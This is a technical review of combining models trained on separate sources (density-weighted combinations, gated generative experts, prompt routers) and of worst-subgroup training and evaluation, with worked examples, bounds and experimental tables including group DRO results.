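Worst-mixture training needs access to every source's data, at least through repeated rounds of communication, but some developers have only the finished models. Hospitals, for example, may agree to share a model but not their patients' records. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, point out that the recordings used to train a speech recognition model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that teams often no longer have them for older models. The paper studies how to combine p such models into one predictor that works on any mixture of the sources, a problem called multiple-source adaptation.

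### Weighting models by the likely source of an input

Suppose that each model h_k has an expected loss of at most ε on source k, and that the loss is convex in the prediction. Suppose also that all sources share a labelling function f, so the correct label of an input doesn't depend on its source. The learner has access to D_k(x), the probability of input x in source k, which it can estimate from unlabelled data.

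The simplest combination is a fixed weighted average of the models, and it can fail badly. Suppose source A contains only the input a, with label 1, and source B contains only the input b, with label 0. One model always predicts 1 and the other always predicts 0, so each is perfect on its own source. An average that gives the first model weight w predicts w for both inputs. Its absolute loss is 1 − w on a and w on b, so its loss on an even mixture is 1/2 for every w.

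Mansour and colleagues let the weights depend on the input instead. For weights z that sum to one, their density-weighted combination is

h_z(x) = Σ_k [ z_k D_k(x) / (z_1 D_1(x) + … + z_p D_p(x)) ] h_k(x).

By Bayes' theorem, the term in square brackets is the probability that x came from source k if the sources have shares z. In the example, a can only have come from source A, so the rule predicts 1 for a. Likewise, it predicts 0 for b. The rule therefore has zero loss on every mixture, as long as both weights are positive.

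If the learner knows the target mixture λ, it can set z = λ. Because the loss is convex, the loss of h_λ on D_λ is then at most

Σ_x D_λ(x) Σ_k [ λ_k D_k(x)/D_λ(x) ] ℓ(h_k(x), f(x)) = Σ_k λ_k L_k(h_k) ≤ ε.

The factor D_λ(x) cancels, which leaves each model's loss on its own source.

### One set of weights for every mixture

When λ is unknown, equal weights guarantee only a loss of at most pε. Suppose that source 1 contains only the input a, whose label is 1, and that its model predicts 0.9 for a. Source 2 contains a 10% of the time and b otherwise, and its model is right on b but predicts 0 for a. Each model has a loss of 0.1 on its own source. With equal weights, the rule predicts 0.82 for a, so its loss on source 1 is 0.18. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it predicts 0.90 for a and is still right on b, because b occurs only in source 2. Its loss is then 0.10 on source 1 and 0.01 on source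 2.

Mansour and colleagues prove that weights this good always exist: for some z, the loss of h_z is at most ε, plus an arbitrarily small amount, on every mixture. Let L_k(z) be the loss of h_z on source k, let L̄ = Σ_j z_j L_j(z), and choose a small η > 0. The proof considers the map that replaces each z_k with

(z_k L_k(z) + η/p) / (L̄ + η).

The new weights also sum to one, and sources with high losses gain weight. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the simplex to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Setting the new z_k equal to the old one and solving gives

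L_k(z) = L̄ + η − η/(p z_k),

so no source has a loss above L̄ + η. But L̄ is the loss of h_z on the mixture with weights z, for which the rule has exactly the right weights, so it is at most ε. By linearity, the loss on every other mixture is at most ε + η. (A second small correction keeps the denominator of h_z positive, which makes the map continuous.)

The fixed-point step would also equalise the losses of fixed averages across sources, but the common loss could be high. In the two-input example, it is 1/2.

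The right z depends on the labelling function f, which the learner doesn't know. For losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, such as absolute loss, any two labelling functions consistent with the models' guarantees differ by at most 2ε on any mixture, so weights chosen for one of them give a loss of at most about 3ε for all. If each model has a loss of 5% on its own source, weights chosen without labels give a loss of at most about 15%.

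The 2008 proof gives no method for finding z. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, look for the z that minimises the gap between the highest source loss and L̄. For squared loss and cross-entropy, they write the objective as a difference of two convex functions. Their algorithm replaces the second function with its tangent at the current z, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. It may stop at a point that isn't the global minimum, but this is easy to check because the gap is never negative and the fixed-point theorem shows that it can be made almost zero. Measuring the gap takes labelled examples from each source, but far fewer than training a model would, since z has only p entries.

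### Conflicting labels and estimated densities

The guarantee can fail if the same input has different labels in different sources, because D_k(x) does not depend on the labels. Hoffman and colleagues bound the loss in this case using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution's probabilities exceed another's. In the simplest case, if no label for any input is more than c times as likely in the target as in any source, their bound approaches cε. If some source never gives a label that the target does give, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens in Mohri and colleagues' example against pooling, where one subgroup's label is always 1 and the other's is a coin toss.

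For models that output probabilities, Hoffman and colleagues also analyse a rule that weights h_k(x, y), the probability model k gives to label y, by the joint probability D_k(x, y). This rule restores the guarantee of ε on every mixture even when labels conflict, but its outputs need not sum to one. Suppose a single input always has label 1 in the first source and label 0 in the second, and each model gives its own source's label a probability of 0.99. The joint rule then gives each label 0.99. Its cross-entropy is 0.01 on every mixture, but only because its probabilities add up to 1.98. Rescaling them to sum to one gives each label 1/2 and raises the loss to 0.69.

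Hoffman and colleagues prove that the rescaled rule keeps the guarantee of ε if the sources agree on the label probabilities for each input and if every source gives every input–label pair some minimum probability. When the sources disagree, Hoffman and colleagues return to weighting by D_k(x), which needs no rescaling but has the weaker bound.

Errors in the estimated densities have a similar effect. If every estimate of D_k(x) is within a factor c of the true value, each model's loss on its estimated source is at most cε. Moving from the estimated mixture back to the real one multiplies the bound by c again, giving a guarantee of about c²ε. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the theory to approximate densities and to targets that are not mixtures of the sources.

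For text, c can be very large, because an estimate that is 10% too high for each word is about 14,000 times too high for a 100-word passage. The rule can still work well, because an error shared by all the sources cancels out of the weights. Instead of estimating densities, a developer can train a classifier to predict which source an input came from, then divide its output for source k by that source's share of the classifier's training data.

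Mansour and colleagues tested the rule by predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They estimated the densities with simple language models based on word frequencies. The density-weighted rule had a lower squared error than a fixed average on an even mixture of the four categories. On mixtures of two categories, it also did better than either single model. However, they set z to the true proportions in each test, so the experiment doesn't show how well one z works for every mixture.

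### A gate over generative models

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, apply the same idea to language models. Each expert π_k is a frozen model that gives a probability π_k(x) to a whole text x. Its error ε_k is the KL divergence from source k's data to the expert, written KL(D_k‖π_k). A gate assigns each text non-negative weights g(x, k) that sum to one over the experts, and the combined model is

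π_g(x) = Σ_k g(x, k) π_k(x).

These probabilities must also sum to one over all texts, which input-dependent weights don't ensure. Suppose there are only two possible texts, and one expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. A gate that always uses the expert with the higher probability gives each text 0.9, for a total of 1.8. Cortes and colleagues therefore allow only gates for which the total is one, and call this set G_1. They sum only over texts in the training data, which in effect assumes that the experts give no probability to any other text.

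The aim is to find the gate that achieves

min over g in G_1 of max over λ of KL(D_λ‖π_g).

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the entropy of D_λ, which is the lowest cross-entropy any model could achieve on D_λ. The objective is therefore the worst-case regret, as in Agarwal and Zhang's method, rather than the worst-case loss.

KL(D_λ‖π_g) is convex in λ, so it reaches its maximum over the simplex at a single source. Cortes and colleagues can therefore replace it with Σ_k λ_k KL(D_k‖π_g), which has the same maximum but is linear in λ. For any gate, the mixtures that maximise this sum form a convex set, and for any mixture, the gates that minimise it also form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued maps, then gives the robust gate g* and a mixture λ* that are best responses to each other.

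To bound its error, they compare it with a constant gate that gives expert k a weight proportional to exp(ε_k). The result is

KL(D_λ‖π_g*) ≤ log Σ_k exp(ε_k) − J(λ) − (overlap).

The overlap term is positive when several experts give probability to the same texts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence J(λ) = Σ_k λ_k KL(D_k‖D_λ) measures how different the sources are. For three sources with no texts in common and ε_k = 0.1, an even mixture has J = log 3 and a bound of 0.1.

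The worst case for such sources is a single source, where J is zero and the bound is 1.2. Cortes and colleagues' conclusion that the worst-case error is at most the largest ε_k therefore doesn't follow. No model can do much better than 1.2, because it has to divide a total probability of one between the three sources. At least one source gets a third or less, so the divergence from that source is at least log 3, or about 1.1.

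This penalty applies to a whole text, not to each token (a word or part of a word), so over 500 tokens it comes to 0.002 per token. Even the constant gate with equal weights has a divergence of at most ε_k + log p from source k. When it generates text, it weights each expert's next-token prediction in proportion to the probability that expert gave to the text so far. It is therefore a density-weighted combination in the sense of Mansour and colleagues, with the experts supplying the densities. It needs no training, which makes it a natural baseline, but the main experiments don't include it.

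Limiting the allowed mixtures helps here too. Suppose one expert has an error of 0.01 and another has an error of 0.5, but the second expert's source never supplies more than 5% of the target. A constant gate with weights 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of at most 0.06 on every allowed mixture, compared with a guarantee of 0.98 over the full simplex.

### How much data the gate needs

Because the experts are frozen, the generalisation bound depends on the complexity of the gates and not on that of the experts. With m texts from each source, and log-probabilities between −M and M, the expected log loss exceeds the empirical one by at most

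2√2 C e^M R_m(G_1) + M √( log(p/δ) / (2m) )

for every gate and every mixture, with probability at least 1 − δ. R_m(G_1) is a version of Rademacher complexity for functions with several outputs, and C is the largest Euclidean length of the vector (π_1(x), …, π_p(x)). The proof bounds each source separately and averages, as Mohri and colleagues do for the full simplex.

The factor e^M makes the bound useless for text. At a loss of 4.7 per token, a text of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −470, so e^M is more than 10²⁰⁰. The factor appears because the proof bounds the numerator and denominator of a ratio separately. If every gate gives each expert a weight of at least c, the ratio is at most 1/c, so 1/c can replace C e^M. For c = 0.01, this is 100. The bound also requires the experts to be fixed before the gate's sample is drawn, so a developer should train the gate on texts that the experts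 have not seen.

In the practical algorithm, the gate is a small neural network that takes the whole text as input. An adversary raises the weights of sources with high losses by the exponential rule, and a third variable penalises the gate when its probabilities don't sum to one. The entropy of real text is unknown, so the adversary uses cross-entropy, and the algorithm minimises the worst loss rather than the worst regret.

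A model whose gate depends on the whole text can't generate one token at a time. Rejection sampling avoids this by drawing whole texts from an even mixture of the experts and keeping each with probability π_g(x)/Σ_k π_k(x), which accepts about one in p. Another method, which needs less compute, trains a router on texts sampled this way to predict the weights from the preceding tokens alone.

### Experiments with gated models

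The first experiment used sequences of numbers from 0 to 99. Each number was one more than the last in one source and one less in the other. On every test mixture, the gated model had a lower loss than a single model trained on an even mixture of the sources, even when the single model had one and a half times as many parameters as the two experts together. The gated model also did better than single models trained on exactly the test mixture when each source supplied between 30% and 70% of the test data, but those models did better when nearly all the test data came from one source.

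Cortes and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between the two rules, but any model that compares the last two numbers can identify which rule applies. Uncertainty about the rule adds only log 2 to the loss per sequence, and it does so for the gated model too. The experiment seems to show that the single models were hard to train, not that one model cannot represent both sources.

The second set of experiments used Wikipedia, source code and educational web pages. The table gives the average loss per token over several runs.

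| Model | About 20 million parameters | About 4.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single model trained on all three sources | 5.133 | 4.829 |
| Mixture of experts trained jointly | 5.080 | – |
| Frozen experts with a gate | 4.994 | 4.734 |

These small-model figures come from runs that differed only in their random seeds. When the training data also varied, the gated model averaged 5.087 and the single model 5.306, but with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.26, respectively.

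For the large models, the 0.095 reduction in loss corresponds to about 9% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The gate had only 2.5 million parameters. But the single model's loss fell by only 0.3 when its size grew almost 250-fold, which suggests that the large models were trained too little to benefit from their size. Longer training might change the comparison.

The theory doesn't explain the improvement. Cortes and colleagues argue that a single model's average divergence from the sources is at least J(λ), whereas J(λ) lowers the bound for the gated model. But that minimum average divergence applies to every model, including gated ones, while the gated model's bound concerns divergence from the mixture, which a large enough single model could reduce to zero. J(λ) is also at most log 3 per text, or 0.011 per token for a 100-token text, about a ninth of the measured improvement.

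### Routing each prompt to one model

A gate over whole texts has to run every expert, whereas a router picks one model for each prompt and only that model has to run. In *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025), Dann, Mansour and colleagues give a routing method that is about as accurate on any mixture as the best single model. Their workshop paper, *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (2024), describes an earlier version in detail.

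Each model's answer to a prompt gets a score between 0 and 1, and the scoring rule is the same for every source. The router f gives model k a probability f(k|x) of answering prompt x. Let v_k be the average score of source k's own expert on that source. If the router uses the density weights for the true mixture λ, its average score is

Σ_x D_λ(x) Σ_k [ λ_k D_k(x)/D_λ(x) ] × (score of expert k on x) = Σ_k λ_k v_k,

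exactly what it would get by sending every prompt to the expert for the source it came from. Suppose one expert scores 0.8 on its own source and 0.4 on the other, while the second scores 0.7 on its own and 0.5 on the first. On an even mixture, either expert alone scores 0.6 and the density-weighted router scores 0.75.

For an unknown mixture, the average score is linear in the router's probabilities, so an ordinary minimax theorem shows that a single router can match Σ_k λ_k v_k on every mixture. Mansour and colleagues needed Brouwer's theorem in 2008 because the loss of h_z is not convex in z.

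The algorithm of Dann and colleagues is also set up as a game. In each round it draws a prompt from every source and compares the router's score with a benchmark. Hedge increases the weight of the sources where the router falls furthest below the benchmark, and the router is then updated to score better on the weighted prompts. (The printed update for Hedge has the wrong sign.) The benchmark can be either the best score any expert got on that prompt or the score of the source's own expert. The first is too high when scores are noisy, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than any expert's average.

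With the second benchmark, and a class of routers that includes the density-weighted ones, the router's average score on D_λ falls short of Σ_k λ_k v_k by at most an optimisation error of order 1/√T after T rounds, plus a sampling error whose main term is of order

√( log(|F|/δ) Σ_k λ_k²/m_k ),

where F is the class of routers. The sum is again one divided by the effective sample size, so a mixture dominated by a source with few scored prompts has the weakest guarantee. If each expert is the best available model on its own source, no single model can score more than Σ_k λ_k v_k on the mixture.

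Dann and colleagues tested the algorithm on MixInstruct, which has prompts from five datasets and answers from 11 open language models. They measured answer quality by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer. They built the router from a pretrained model with two billion parameters. The baseline was the same router trained with equal, fixed weights on the five datasets. The table shows the shortfall against each benchmark on the worst mixture, with the baseline first and the robust router second.

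| Training loss and benchmark | Shortfall from best expert per prompt | Shortfall from source's own expert |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, best expert per prompt | 4.60 → 4.28 | 1.65 → 0.49 |
| Linear, source's own expert | 4.60 → 7.09 | 1.64 → 1.08 |
| Logistic, best expert per prompt | 2.70 → 2.37 | −0.06 → −0.39 |
| Logistic, source's own expert | 7.90 → 7.84 | 0.58 → 0.23 |

Robust weights always reduced the shortfall from the benchmark used in training, but in one case they greatly increased the shortfall from the other benchmark. The training loss mattered more than the weights. When the benchmark was the best expert for each prompt, switching from linear to logistic loss helped the baseline more than robust weights did. The robust version with logistic loss did slightly better than always using the source's own expert. A router can do this when another model is better on some of the prompts.

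Much other work on routing aims to save money. For example, *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each prompt to the smallest model that can handle it and can use models added after the router was trained. Such a router has no performance guarantee when the mix of prompts changes, unless its training also accounts for such changes.

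### Combining or retraining

If the data are no longer available, combining existing models may be the only option. Updates also take less computation, since adding a source requires only one new model and new weights. Even when all the data are available, separate models can do better if each task is easy alone but a shared model of limited size handles them badly together. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, a single model that translates English into both French and German may confuse the two vocabularies, but a gate can identify the requested language from the prompt.

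Combining can also beat retraining when the model family is simple, as with Gaussians of a fixed variance. If the data are an even mixture of two distant Gaussians, the best single Gaussian is centred halfway between them, where there are almost no data, whereas the average of the two fits the mixture exactly. Cortes and colleagues state that combining and retraining give the same result for linear families, in which they include exponential families, but that can't be right for these Gaussians.

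Retraining on all the data is better than combining separate models when the sources have a lot in common. If four sources with 1,000 examples each share the same best predictor, training on all 4,000 roughly halves the estimation error of a model trained on one source. A combination can't make up this difference, because its guarantee is only as good as the weakest model's ε. A source with 100 examples will probably produce a poor model, and prompts from that source will still go to it.

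A combination also can't supply a skill that none of its models has. In another example from Cortes and colleagues, one expert is trained on texts about cats and another on texts about dogs, and neither can write a good comparison of the two. A single model trained on texts that compare them could learn to write one.

Combining models has no advantage over using a single model if the sources have the same input distribution but different labels, and nobody knows which source an input came from. The density weights are then the same for every input, so the combination is a fixed average of the models.

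## Testing worst-mixture training on real data

In experiments published in 2026, training for the worst subgroup raised that subgroup's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on some datasets and lowered it on others. The effect depends on how the developer defines the subgroups, whether the model can fit its training data perfectly, and what kind of shift occurs. The effect is also hard to measure because the subgroups of most concern usually have the fewest test examples.

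### Measuring loss by subgroup

Accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of the accuracies on its subgroups, so a developer should report the accuracy on each subgroup, from which readers can calculate it for any mixture. But the figure for a rare subgroup may be very uncertain. If a rare subgroup has 50 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, and narrowing it to ±3 takes about 700 examples. If a common subgroup has 2,000 test examples and an accuracy of 90%, the estimate for an even mixture of the two is 85% ± 6 points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the rare subgroup.

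Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because only the examples they disagree on affect the difference. If the models disagree on about five of the 50, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±9 points. With a separate sample of 50 for each model, it would be ±16.

Reporting only the lowest subgroup accuracy tends to underestimate how well a model does on its worst subgroup. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on every subgroup and each has 50 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 71% with ten subgroups and about 66% with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) presents a collection of image datasets with artificially added styles. The collection has this problem because its number of groups grows with the square of the number of classes. The paper proposes a measure based on the three worst groups instead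 of one. With eight classes, choosing models by this measure almost always gave fairer results.

Unlabelled data are a poor substitute for labelled test data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy under shift without labels. On each of its three subpopulation datasets, at most one method ranked models well (a rank correlation above 0.7), and many had negative correlations. These methods often rely on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. On CelebA, for instance, ordinary models confidently classify blond men as not blond.

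### Worst-case loss without a list of subgroups

A developer may not know which subgroups to test. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a finished model's loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. This is the conditional value-at-risk that Duchi and colleagues minimise in training. Here, however, the developer chooses which attributes may define a subpopulation, such as age, region or the length of a prompt. The estimate takes four steps:

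1. On part of the test data, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss on an example from its attributes.
2. Find the cut-off that the predicted loss exceeds on a share α of the examples.
3. On the rest of the test data, average the predicted losses in the worst share α. Then add a correction, the average of actual minus predicted loss on the examples above the cut-off.
4. Repeat with the parts of the data exchanged, and average the results.

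If the share of held-out examples above the cut-off is exactly α, the regression's predicted losses cancel, and the estimate is the average actual loss on those examples. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out examples and α is 0.1. If the 100 with the highest predicted losses have an average predicted loss of 0.40 and an average actual loss of 0.35, the estimate is 0.35.

Small errors in the regression do little harm, because they matter only if they move examples across the cut-off, and examples near the cut-off have similar expected losses. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n, and that ordinary confidence intervals are valid, even if the regression's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3). But a bad regression makes the model look safer than it is, because the examples it picks out have a lower expected loss than the true worst ones. The developer should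 at least check that the regression predicts held-out losses better than a constant does.

A developer can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which the worst-case loss stays below it. A smaller α means the model performs acceptably on smaller subpopulations.

Li and colleagues applied the method to predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as random forests and boosted trees, both on average and on the worst subpopulations. But every model did badly on small subpopulations, with a loss up to six times the average for α = 5%.

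A second test compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images. All four had accuracies of about 60% on images from 2003 to 2013. A model trained to find features that hold across regions and years had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, had the lowest worst-case loss. The CLIP model was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018 (56%, compared with 51–53% for the others) and on images from Africa (38%, compared with 31–33%). The worst-case estimate therefore identified the best model without using later images. However, this is only one comparison of four models, and CLIP's pretraining on 400 million image–text pairs may have helped with changes unrelated to subgroup proportions.

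### The experiments of 2019

Mohri and colleagues tested worst-mixture training on three datasets. On the Adult census data, they trained logistic regression to predict income for people with and without doctorates. They also trained a small recurrent language model on film dialogue and the Penn Treebank, a collection of written documents. The table compares models trained on one subgroup alone, on the pooled data and for the worst mixture. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

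| Test subgroup | That subgroup alone | Pooled | Worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, doctorates (accuracy) | 73.6% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Adult, others (accuracy) | 82.3% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Documents (perplexity) | 84.0 | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Conversation (perplexity) | 61.0 | 62.5 | 78.5 |

On Adult, worst-mixture training closed about half the gap between the pooled model and the one trained only on people with doctorates. Overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. At these rates, in a population the size of the training set, the worst-mixture model would make about eight more correct predictions than the pooled model for people with doctorates and about 660 more errors for everyone else. It is more accurate overall only when people with doctorates make up more than about 52% of the target.

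The gain is also uncertain. Mohri and colleagues averaged over 50 runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from a small test sample. Adult's standard test file has only 181 people with doctorates, so a gain of 1.9 points among them would amount to three or four people.

In the language experiment, worst-mixture training brought document perplexity close to that of the model trained only on documents, but raised conversation perplexity by a quarter. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.12 on documents and rose by 0.23 on conversation. Unlike perplexity, cross-entropy is linear in the mixture, so worst-mixture training lowers it overall only if documents supply more than about two thirds of the words. If the models trained on one source show the best achievable loss, the worst regret rose from 0.14 to 0.25. Documents had the higher loss mainly because they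 are harder to predict, not because the pooled model fit them poorly.

The third experiment used three Fashion-MNIST classes (shirts, pullovers and T-shirts) as the subgroups. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, rose from 71.2% with pooled training to 74.5% with worst-mixture training, but the standard deviations between runs were 7.8 and 6.0 points respectively. If both accuracies were normally distributed with these standard deviations, a developer who trained each model once would see the pooled model do better on shirts more than a third of the time.

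### Why large networks can ignore the weights

These models were too small to make the problem of perfect fitting obvious. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, with a loss close to zero on each subgroup. The weighted average is then close to zero for any λ, so the adversary can barely increase it by changing λ, although the network may still do badly on new examples from a rare subgroup.

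Weights could still matter if they affected which of the many perfect fits training finds, but they may not. Suppose a linear model with more parameters than training examples is trained by gradient descent on squared loss, starting with all parameters at zero. Each step adds a multiple of every training input to the parameters, so the parameters are always a linear combination of the inputs. The weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so training that reaches zero loss must end there whatever the weights.

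For example, let the inputs be (1, 1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label −1. Training ends at the parameters (1, 0, −1) whether the second example has weight 1 or weight 100. The argument also applies to weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

Deep networks are not linear, so this doesn't prove that weights have no effect on them. But Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which importance weights had little effect on neural networks without regularisation. They then ran similar tests with group DRO on three datasets:

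- Waterbirds, in which birds appear on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA, in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The smallest subgroup has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

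They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and the language model BERT on the third. The table gives test accuracy on the worst subgroup, with pooled training before the arrow and group DRO after it.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation, to convergence | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
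| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both kinds of training reached at least 99% accuracy on every training subgroup. Group DRO still raised worst-group test accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, though it barely changed it on MultiNLI and didn't change it on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues write that it gave no improvement in this setting, but the Waterbirds result suggests that how a network is trained can matter even when it fits all the training data.

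With a stronger penalty or an earlier stop, the network can no longer fit every training example, and pooled training fits the rare subgroup worst. Under the strong penalty, pooled training classified only 36% of the training images in the worst Waterbirds subgroup correctly, whereas group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. The penalty also reduces the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Regularisation therefore helps the worst subgroup only when the training objective also protects that subgroup.

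Adding C/√m_k to each subgroup's loss raised worst-subgroup accuracy on Waterbirds further, from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The added term is larger for smaller subgroups because their accuracy is expected to drop more between training and test. Without the term, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest subgroup and 1.0 for the largest.

Fixed weights can achieve much of group DRO's gain in worst-subgroup accuracy. After a wider search over settings, sampling every subgroup equally often gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO and 63.7% and 47.8% for pooled training. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than pooling (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling raises the smallest subgroup's weight the most, whether or not that subgroup has the highest loss. Group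 DRO instead adjusts the weights according to the losses.

### Removing examples and retraining the last layer

Another response is to discard data until every subgroup is the same size. This can work even when a network fits its data perfectly, because removing examples changes which functions fit the remaining data. In the linear example, removing one of the two inputs would change the final parameters.

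Balancing Waterbirds by subsampling leaves 224 of its 4,795 images, whereas weighting all the images for an even target gives an effective sample size of about 650. Subsampling therefore loses information that weighting could use if the image weights affected the trained network. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing could compete with more elaborate methods.

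Last-layer retraining uses more of the data. The developer first trains a network on all of it, then refits only the last layer on a small balanced sample. This works if the network has learned useful features for the rare subgroup but combines them badly. A bird classifier may detect both beaks and water but rely too much on water. Retraining the last layer can shift weight to beaks without the network having to relearn how to recognise them.

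If the balanced sample is separate from the data that trained the features, the mixture bounds apply to the retrained layer, with H as the class of linear models on those features. The bounds may still guarantee little, because ResNet50 has 2,048 features and a balanced sample of a rare subgroup may have only a few hundred examples.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. Their main results assume that subgroup labels are unavailable for both training and validation, so methods such as group DRO treat each class as a subgroup.

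Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-subgroup accuracy was 59.9% for pooled training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. But results varied widely between datasets. Group DRO raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and this increase accounts for 60% of its average gain. It did worse than pooled training on five of the datasets.

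The type of shift explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues balanced the data either for training the features or for training the final classifier, to find out which part of a network has to change. The table shows the average improvement in worst-subgroup accuracy over pooled training.

| Shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation (an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing) | +8.1 | −0.3 |
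| Class imbalance (some labels are rare in training) | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare in training) | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation (some attributes are absent from training) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helps with spurious correlations and rare classes because the features are already adequate. If an attribute is rare, the network may not have learned the right features for it, and a new last layer can't add them. The mixture bounds don't cover attributes that are absent from training, so there was no reason to expect a gain for those attributes.

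BREEDS, a benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues (2020), tests this last case. It uses the category hierarchy of ImageNet, a large image collection, to put different kinds of the same thing in the training and test data. A model might train on some species of bear and then have to recognise others as bears. Yang and colleagues used one of its datasets, Living17, which has 17 classes of living things. Pooled training was 27.7% accurate on the worst class, and the 17 algorithms in their main results ranged from 24.3% to 33.1%. The test set has about 100 images per class, which measures each class's accuracy only to within about nine points, so the best result, 5.4 points above pooled training, is weak evidence of progress.

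The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-subgroup accuracy 15.0 points lower than stopping at the best possible point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no subgroup labels, left it only 1.8 points lower. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also gave consistent gains.

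Raising worst-subgroup accuracy can lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A classifier that finds 60 of them and raises 27 false alarms is 60% accurate on the worse class and has a precision of 69%. Lowering its threshold might let it find 85 of them but raise 135 false alarms. Accuracy on the worse class would then rise to 85%, but precision would fall to 39%. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-subgroup accuracy and worst-case precision, so a clinic needs to see both measures.

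### Results from 2026

Kim and colleagues report some of the largest recent gains. They adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, using group DRO on subgroups estimated by clustering. TabPFN predicts an example's label by attending more to some labelled examples than to others. The method retrains only the small network, with 0.016% of the model's parameters, that adjusts this attention. In their simulation, the median share of attention that minority-group examples gave to their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

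The table gives accuracy on four subgroups, formed by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the label. "Mean" weights the four subgroups equally, and both columns average over the attributes tested.

| Data and method | Mean | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| Five benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| Five benchmarks, group DRO | 79.3% | 72.6% |
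| Adult, TabPFN | 75.3% | 49.2% |
| Adult, group DRO | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Massachusetts incomes, TabPFN | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| Massachusetts incomes, group DRO | 80.0% | 70.9% |

The gain on the five benchmarks came from changing the objective, since training the same few parameters on pooled loss gave a worst-subgroup accuracy of only 47.3%. Group DRO on estimated subgroups also improved four other pretrained tabular models, by an average of 19 points. But it made results worse in Massachusetts, where TabPFN already did fairly well on every subgroup.

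Some of the gain probably comes from balancing the labels. Most people in the Adult data earn less than $50,000, so a model trained for overall accuracy predicts high incomes too rarely. The subgroups are defined partly by the label, so one of them might be women with high incomes. Predicting high incomes more often raises accuracy on that subgroup. The equal-weight mean rises too, but it doesn't measure accuracy in the actual population.

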